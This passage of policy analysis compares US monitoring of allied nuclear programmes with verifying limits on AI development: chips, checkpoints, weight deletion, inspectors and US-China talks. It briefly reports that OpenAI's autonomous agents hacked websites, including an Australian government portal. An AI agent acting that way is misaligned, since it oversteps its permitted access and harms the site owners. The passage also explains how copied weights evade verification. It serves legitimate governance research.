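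By then South Korea had accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires a country to declare much more of its nuclear work and gives inspectors wider access. The protocol entered into force in February 2004. South Korea had refused two IAEA requests to visit its laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not allow them to take samples, and it still said that the laser research involved no nuclear material. In August, in its first report under the protocol, it declared that the research had involved nuclear material and said that the government had discovered the experiments in June.

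The Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2004) quotes a diplomat in Vienna who doubted that senior officials were unaware of the work, because it had involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment, and because South Korea had misled the agency before. Even if senior officials did know, the reporting duty still gave them a reason to disclose the work. The duty probably did less to reveal the plutonium experiment, because the IAEA already had physical evidence of it. South Korea signed the protocol in June 1999, but this did not prevent the laser enrichment experiments, which began about seven months later.

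It is unclear whether Washington knew about any of this at the time. Neither the IAEA nor the Arms Control Association mentions an American warning, and the CIA's 1978 study predates most of the work. Knowing that South Korea had bought lasers in the 1970s would not have told Washington what some South Korean scientists did with lasers in 2000. American intelligence may have known more than it shared, but no published document shows that Washington stopped any of these experiments.

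In November 2004 the IAEA's board called South Korea's failure to report its nuclear experiments "of serious concern". The board also noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant and that there was no sign that the work had continued (IAEA, 2004). It did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council.

### How size affected detection

Washington caught the projects that needed foreign plants, large teams or new buildings, such as the French reprocessing contract, Project 890 and the separation plant at INER. Neither US sources nor US pressure is known to have reached the small experiments, in which a few scientists worked inside an existing institute, mostly with equipment it already had. If each insider added a 1% chance of exposure per year, as in the earlier illustration, a group of 14 would have had about a 13% chance of exposure in one year, and 43% over the four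 years before South Korea declared the laser work.

These misses did little harm in nuclear terms, because South Korea could not have made enough plutonium for a bomb without the kind of plant that Washington was already watching for. But the experiments did teach South Korean chemists something about a process that Washington had spent two years keeping from them.

A small AI experiment might matter more. If a dozen researchers find a training method that halves the compute a model needs, their government can use it at once on chips it already owns, without building anything a foreign observer might notice. Large runs would still be more visible than small ones, but the gap between an experiment and a dangerous result would be much shorter than it was in 1982.

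### What rollback would mean for AI

Rollback means ending a programme and removing the means to resume it. For an AI programme, the patron could ask for one or more of the steps in the table, but how much it could confirm varies widely between them.

| Step | What a check can establish | Who could do it | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the chips into sealed storage, or out of the country | That each listed chip is there | Inspectors with the supplier's serial numbers | As long as the seals hold and someone checks them |
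| Reassign the chips to other work | What they are running now | The data centre's operator, a cloud company, or inspectors with access to its records | Hours, unless monitoring continues |
| Halt a training run | That this cluster has stopped | The same | Until someone loads the last saved copy, here or elsewhere |
| Delete the weights | That certain drives no longer hold them | Inspectors with the drives in front of them | Permanently for those drives, but not for any copies |
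| Disperse the team | Where its members work now | The ally's government, former colleagues, public records | Months |

Chips are the closest equivalent to fuel rods in an AI programme. Each can be identified individually, and inspectors could seal them in a warehouse as the IAEA sealed INER's dry storage. Stored chips also lose value as newer ones surpass them. But seals would not cover chips that were never on the inspectors' list, a problem already familiar from chip smuggling.

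Most allies would prefer to reassign the chips to other work because they have paid for them. The patron would then need to keep monitoring the chips, since a cluster that answers customers' questions today could train a model tomorrow. If the ally rents from an American cloud company, that company can monitor how the chips are used for years at little cost. If the ally owns the data centre, it has to let inspectors in, much as Taiwan did. One unannounced visit might catch a training run in progress, but it would give little assurance about the following week.

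Halting a training run mostly just pauses it. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other data needed to resume, in case a machine fails. If engineers stop a 90-day run after 60 days, anyone with the latest checkpoint can do the remaining 30 days later, on other chips and in another country. Taiwan also restarted its reactor, but nobody could move it elsewhere. A request to halt a run therefore achieves little unless the ally also gives up the checkpoints, which again raises the question of deletion.

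An inspector can check that a drive is empty, for example by filling it with random data and then reading all of it back, which works only if the drive has no room left for anything else. But the ally may have copied the weights to other drives. A trillion weights stored at one byte each occupy a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy in about 13 minutes. By contrast, moving the used fuel out of Taiwan took shielded casks, ships and trucks, and about $100 million.

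Copying a model leaves the original in place, unlike removing a fuel rod, so even a perfect inventory of known drives cannot show how many copies exist. Copying also leaves no residue like the dust in Seoul, from which the IAEA could tell fifteen years later that someone had separated plutonium there, and then that this had happened no later than 1982. Power bills and cloud records might show that a run took place, but not where the weights had gone.

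Deleting the weights would be more convincing if the ally had kept them in one monitored data centre from the start, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, because inspectors could first check the record of what had left the site. A patron that had once been able to query the model could also watch for copies, since models behave in distinctive ways that testers can recognise. This would work if a company sold the copied model openly, but not if an army ran it in secret.

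Time might also help, because a deleted model's lead over open models lasts only some months. A hidden copy therefore soon stops mattering if the patron is worried that an ally has pulled ahead of its rivals. But if the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the copy stays dangerous however far other models advance.

Deletion also destroys evidence. South Korea dismantled its uranium metal laboratories in 1994, and ten years later the IAEA could not confirm how much metal they had made. An ally that wiped its machines to show good faith would erase the training records that could show what it had built and who had copied it. A patron would want copies of those records before the deletion, but the ally might refuse because they would also reveal how it trains its models.

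### People who know how

Know-how was as hard to remove in the nuclear cases as it would be in AI. The scientists who had worked on plutonium in the 1970s kept their knowledge after Washington closed their laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists says that Taiwan's INER had more than 1,100 staff by 1985 and was still doing development work on the chemistry of used fuel. In 1978 the CIA wrote that Seoul would soon have to decide what to do with its nuclear researchers. Within a few years, scientists in both countries were separating plutonium or preparing to.

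The nuclear scientists, though, needed several kilograms of plutonium as well as know-how, and inspectors could count the fuel rods it would come from. AI researchers need chips, but allies have large numbers of them for ordinary business. Controlling chips therefore holds back an experienced AI team much less than controlling plutonium held back INER's chemists. An experienced team also needs fewer chips to repeat its work, because developers spend a large share of their compute on experiments to find out what works.

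Dispersing an AI team could make things worse. A reprocessing chemist who left INER for a power company could do little with that skill without a plant, but an engineer from an AI project that has shut down will probably join another AI company and bring the training methods along. Breaking up one team of 50 could therefore improve several others. Engineers are free to change jobs, so no democratic government could stop this for long.

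The American approach to INER's scientists may therefore be the better model. Washington kept them working on permitted projects with Americans, who had a reason to visit and could notice when someone's research changed direction. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan did something similar on a larger scale, paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research through a centre in Moscow. An AI version might fund the team to work on safety testing with an American or international partner. It would cost far more per person than the Moscow programme, because commercial laboratories would bid for the same people. The partner would also have to be more alert than the Americans at INER, whose permitted projects went on for years while the scientists' colleagues built a separation plant.

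## Assuring other countries

In June 1978 the CIA could tell the White House with some confidence that South Korea was not designing a nuclear weapon. Its study stayed secret for decades, so it could not reassure Japan, North Korea or anyone else who wanted to know. Monitoring can give a patron the knowledge to decide whether to press an ally, and it can also give other countries the assurance they need before they show restraint themselves. Washington's sources gave it a fair amount of knowledge about South Korea and Taiwan, but very little that it could use to assure other countries.

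### Why Washington's word may not be enough

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, and Washington told Beijing that a South Korean laboratory was within the limit, Chinese officials would ask how Washington knew. They would also wonder whether Washington would admit it if the laboratory broke the limit, since a South Korean model that was good at planning air defence would help American forces too.

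Washington could hardly answer by showing its evidence. While Chang Hsien-yi was still at INER, releasing one of his photographs could have led Taiwanese security officers to him. Releasing a test result from an AI laboratory would leave an agent there just as exposed, because only a few people see any given result. Releasing an intercepted message shows the other side which of its lines are insecure, and a cloud company's records belong partly to its customers. Often the patron can safely release only its conclusion.

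The United States has sometimes released more of its intelligence. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played intercepted conversations to the UN Security Council and showed drawings of the mobile weapons laboratories that Curveball had invented. Governments that remember this have reason to discount American intelligence, even when the United States uses it to clear a country rather than accuse one.

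Washington has also vouched for an ally and been wrong. In 1961 President Kennedy got the Israeli prime minister's permission to tell Arab governments that American scientists had found no sign of weapons work at the Dimona reactor. Israel was planning an underground reprocessing plant there and kept it hidden from later American visitors. An Arab government that relied on the American account would have been misled even if Washington was honest.

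A rough calculation separates these two problems, missing a violation and hiding one. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the South Korean laboratory is over the limit. American sources miss a violation with probability $m$, and Washington hides one that it finds with probability $c$. Ignoring false alarms, once Washington has cleared the laboratory, Beijing should put the chance of a violation at

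$$\frac{0.2\,[m+(1-m)c]}{0.2\,[m+(1-m)c]+0.8}.$$

If $m$ is 0.3, the miss rate in the earlier example of 200 institutions, and there is no cover-up, the chance of a violation falls from 20% to 7%. Washington's own estimate is also 7%, because it knows whether it is hiding anything. If Beijing expects Washington to hide half of what it finds, the chance falls only to 14%, and if it expects Washington to hide everything, the chance stays at 20%. An international inspectorate that missed half of all violations but hid only a tenth of those it found would lower the chance to 12%. Inspectors who miss more than the CIA could therefore reassure Beijing more, if Beijing expects Washington to hide at least half of what it finds.

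### What IAEA inspectors added

The IAEA had some of these advantages in the nuclear cases. Its inspectors came from many countries and reported to a board on which the Soviet Union, North Korea's protector, had a seat. They visited on a regular schedule, whether or not Washington suspected anything. Taiwan lost its place in the agency in 1971, after the United Nations recognised Beijing as the government of China, but the inspections continued under an agreement that included the United States.

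Inspectors could vouch for the nuclear material they had counted, but in the 1970s they had little power to look for work that a government had not declared. When South Korea's undeclared experiments became public in 2004, North Korea cited them as a reason to stay away from talks about its own weapons. An American statement that the experiments were harmless would not have removed that excuse, but the International Atomic Energy Agency could at least publish measurements.

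The agency also needs help from governments with spies. Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. In North Korea, the two sources supported each other. In 1992 the agency's own samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The following February the agency's head, Hans Blix, showed its board American satellite images of a suspected waste site that North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. The board demanded access to the site, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Board members did not have to rely on the American images alone, because the agency's samples also suggested that North Korea's declaration was false.

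Inspectors can also contradict the country that gives them tips. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded Iraq anyway, but his finding gave other governments a sound reason to doubt the American case.

### Who inspected whom in past treaties

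Treaties have not always used an international inspectorate. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, counts the inspection arrangements in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, Sweden. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper distinguishes inspectors sent by the parties, inspectors from a body created by the treaty, and inspectors borrowed from an existing organisation. It calls the last two kinds institutional.

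| Kind of treaty | Parties inspect each other | Institutional inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 95% | 4.9% |
| Multilateral | About 53%, by subtraction | 47.4% |

The percentages fit a total of 99 mechanisms, 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral, so they seem to be shares of mechanisms rather than treaties. A treaty with many kinds of inspection would then count many times. The work also came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the analysts published it as a blog post. Still, the counting method alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

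An international inspection staff is useful because a hundred governments cannot easily arrange to inspect one another, as two can, and because its findings are harder for a government to dismiss as political. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors at a time lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. Each side had to accept what it asked of the other, whereas Taiwan never had a similar right to inspect sites in the United States.

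The database also contains ten clauses that forbid interfering with national technical means (a state's own satellites and other monitoring from outside) and seven that forbid concealment from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all seventeen are in bilateral treaties. But the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which has more than twenty parties, contains both kinds of clause, so either the count is incomplete or the database treats that treaty as a deal between two blocs. The 1996 nuclear test ban, which is not in force, also forbids interference. Most such clauses come from agreements between rivals, and the United States has none with South Korea or France about AI. An ally with no such clause would break no promise by putting its data centres underground or encrypting its traffic.

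Treaties often let a member demand a special inspection of another member it suspects of a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that governments have not used this right against a violator with a great power as its patron. Most American allies have such a patron in the United States. A small country that suspected a South Korean laboratory would have to accuse an American ally in public, while Washington might prefer to handle the matter privately.

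Their proposed AI inspectorate would avoid the problem by using automatic triggers. It would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and unusual patterns would start an inspection without any accusation. This is sensible, but many of the alarms would be false, as in the earlier example of 200 institutions, and the inspectorate would have trouble hiring people to investigate them. The analysts estimate that an international inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 or more.

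### Designs for verifying an AI treaty

Several groups have proposed ways to verify a treaty on AI, usually with the United States and China in mind. They agree that verification should focus on chips, but differ on how much to rely on intelligence gathering.

Scher and Thiergart start with inspectors, who could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. Better technology, such as a limit on the speed of connections between groups of chips, would later make the visits less intrusive. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and slow external ones can still run a model that answers users' questions, but it cannot efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on anyone discovering secret data centres, so they see little need for spies. They expect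 more from whistleblowers and interviews, which have a long record in other fields.

Baker and colleagues make national intelligence one of their six layers of checks. They say that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. But the layers that depend on hardware can be cheated until engineers do much more research, so an early agreement would have to rely on the layers that depend on people. One drawback they list for intelligence is that third parties have difficulty verifying it.

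*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most detailed answer to that problem. Its method relies on fingerprints of data. A computer can reduce any file to a short string of characters that changes if the file changes. Devices on a data centre's network, or security features already present in some chips, would record these strings for the code and data that the centre's chips process. The owner would later bring the code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. A computer there would check them against the strings, run tests that both sides had approved, and release only the results.

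China could then rely on its own engineers' examination of the equipment instead of an American official's summary, and the owner would not have to hand over its model. If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, human assessors could look at selected material inside the neutral data centre and report only whether it complied. In extreme cases the assessors might have to live in isolation for years afterwards, although Harack and his colleagues think this is mostly unworkable.

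Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They would use intelligence for a limited but important purpose, to catch governments that leave sites off their declarations. They do not expect spies or hackers to follow every computation in a rival's data centres, and they would not base an agreement on checks on personnel alone.

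They also ask how worried a verifier should be if a perfect system covers only 80% of a country's computing. In South Korea's case, the verifier should be very worried. The uncovered fifth of the 50,000 chips in the government's order would be 10,000 chips, and the forbidden run in the earlier example needed about 7,300.

MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence, which Scher also helped write, combines these sources of information. A coalition led by the United States and China would track chips and monitor their use. Members would also pass what their intelligence services learned to a common technical body, which could follow up with an inspection. Because the draft restricts research as well as large training runs, MIRI later published *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), on how governments could verify the limits on research. It says countries need justified confidence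 in each other's compliance and cannot simply trust one another to enforce the rules at home.

Countries would also need shared evidence to relax a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers agreements that loosen their limits once, for example, safety research has advanced far enough, and warns that it may be hard to produce evidence all signatories trust. A patron acting alone has a similar difficulty. If it told an ally that the danger had passed and the limit could rise, rivals might suspect it of helping the ally catch up.

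### Borrowing a stronger state's intelligence

Baker and colleagues offer one way for private intelligence to reassure countries that never see it. If the United States and China had a treaty, a third country with no intelligence service able to watch either might still trust each of them to catch the other cheating, because each would want to. The third country would not need to see any evidence itself.

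One country's monitoring can assure others only if that country wants to find violations, can find them, and would act on them. These conditions often hold between rivals, but when a patron monitors its ally, they depend on what the ally is building.

Taiwan's nuclear programme fits the argument quite well. Neither Washington nor Beijing wanted a Taiwanese bomb, which could have drawn the United States into a war with China. Chinese leaders could therefore reasonably have expected the United States to look for the programme and stop it, whatever they thought of American promises in general. They would have been right in the end, though Taiwan's scientists worked on separation for several years in the 1980s before Washington acted.

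Pakistan is the opposite case. Under an American law passed in 1985, Pakistan could receive aid only if the president certified each year that it did not have a nuclear device. Washington needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and presidents signed the certification every year until 1990, by which time the Soviets had withdrawn. Most historians think Pakistan was able to assemble a bomb well before 1990. Although the CIA was watching Pakistan closely, an Indian government that relied on the certifications would have made a serious mistake.

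An allied AI programme could resemble either case. If a French laboratory were training a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, Washington would fear it as much as Beijing would, and China might reasonably count on American pressure. If South Korea were building a military model for use against North Korea or China, Washington might quietly welcome it, and China would then learn nothing from American silence. Other allies, such as Japan, might want the protection but dislike the precedent.

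A government could rely more safely on foreign intelligence if it came from several states with conflicting interests. If American and Chinese services both reported that a programme was clean, a third country would have better grounds for believing it than if only one had. But China probably has fewer sources in Seoul than the United States does, and neither government usually publishes its findings about the other's partners.

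### Monitoring the United States

In the 1970s the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the worry was that more countries would get them. With AI, the most capable models usually appear first in American laboratories, so the newest dangers will probably appear there first too. A monitoring system that covered only American allies would miss them.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that in 2026 its autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear cases, the United States discovered what its ally was doing and threatened to withhold support. Here the risky programme belonged to an American company, and the affected country was an American ally. As far as anyone outside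 knows, Australia had no sources inside OpenAI, and it had little it could threaten to withhold from Washington.

OpenAI can monitor itself and has promised to accept outside evaluators, but it could limit what they see. The American government has legal powers over the laboratories that no foreign government has, but it also wants them to stay ahead of China, so a foreign government would still doubt its word. The closest thing to an outside check is probably the British institute's testing of American models before release, which misses anything the companies do not submit.

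Whistleblowing might work better in the United States than in an allied programme, because American teams are large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting in a given year, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one report from 287 people would be about 94%, though the real figure is lower because colleagues influence each other. But American whistleblower protections would not cover an engineer who told the French government.

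China certainly has the motive to watch American laboratories, which is the other half of Baker and colleagues' argument, but France or Australia would have trouble relying on Chinese monitoring. A Chinese agent who could see a laboratory's test results could probably also steal its research, and Beijing might prefer keeping such a source to warning anyone about a dangerous model. If Beijing did issue a warning, Washington could call it propaganda, and Beijing could not show its evidence without exposing the agent.

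The United States might want other countries to be able to check on it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers commitments by which Washington could show that it was holding back on powerful AI, partly to make a rival less likely to attack while it still could. This would require countries to show one another that their AI systems complied with agreed rules, which the paper lists as an open technical problem. Such commitments might also answer allies who complained that Washington exempted itself.

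### The American understanding with China

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, but not yet about checking it. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In mid-November the incident channel was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and contact depended largely on senior officials reaching each other directly.

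The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described their understanding on military AI in both a broad and a narrow form, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The broad form is that people should be involved in every military decision that AI makes. The narrow form is that a person should be involved in launching any major military operation. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would break the broad rule but not the narrow one.

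The two governments did not include the understanding in any statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was vaguer than Bessent, reporting that Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. When asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

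Neither government has published any way of monitoring the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that they have not explained how it will work. Monitoring would be difficult because a computer can carry out an attack in the same way whether or not an officer approved it first. Harack and colleagues rate the detailed regulation of AI weapons as barely verifiable today and only partly verifiable after five years of work.

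The incident channel might also help if AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would show that it had not ordered an attack. A telephone line would let Washington quickly deny ordering one, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the denial. Logs of the agents' actions would be more convincing, as would a report from evaluators whom both governments trusted, but no such evaluators exist for now.

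The understanding also does not cover the allies. If South Korea let an AI system fire on North Korean aircraft without human approval, it would not break any promise to China. Beijing might still protest to Washington, which would have to say what it knew about its ally's weapons and why anyone should believe its account.

### Three arrangements compared

The table compares the approach of the 1970s, a treaty with its own verification, and a combination of the two. The treaty column applies only if engineers can build the systems described above and the United States joins.

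| | Pressure with inside sources | Treaty verification | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever agents, suppliers and invited visitors can see | Declared sites, by right; hidden ones only if chip tracking or a complaint reveals them | Declared sites by right, with intelligence directing inspectors to hidden ones |
| Assurance to others | Weak, because others have to trust the patron | Potentially strong, for the chips it covers | Strong where inspectors can confirm a tip for themselves |
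| Cost to the alliance | High if the ally discovers an agent or the patron carries out a threat | Lower, since everyone accepts the same checks, but companies worry about their secrets | Moderate; the ally may suspect that inspectors work for the patron |
| Durability | Lasts while the sources stay in place and the ally stays dependent | Lasts until a major member leaves, but the rules need constant revision | Less exposed to the loss of one source or a gap in the rules |
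| Coverage of the patron | None | The same as for other members | The same, with rivals' intelligence as a further check |

An AI treaty would need revising far more often than a chemical weapons treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely hold, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Informants adapt more easily than rules, since an engineer can describe a new training method that no rule mentions. Combining inspections with informants therefore has an advantage over using either alone, but members would have to decide who may pass tips to the inspectors and what the inspectors may pass back. After the revelations about American eavesdropping through the Iraq inspections, an ally would probably insist that the inspectors pass nothing back.

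Baker and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct its interviews. They think a third-party inspectorate is easier to trust, but it takes longer to set up and lacks a major state's intelligence. If an American office sent a Japanese interviewer to a South Korean laboratory, Beijing would probably trust the result only slightly more than a claim from the CIA. It might trust a Brazilian or Indian interviewer more.

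The bottom row of the table is the furthest from anything governments are now discussing. At the Shenzhen summit Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters beforehand that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. For now, a foreign government that wants to know what American laboratories are running has to rely on the laboratories' disclosures, leaks from their staff and its own spies.
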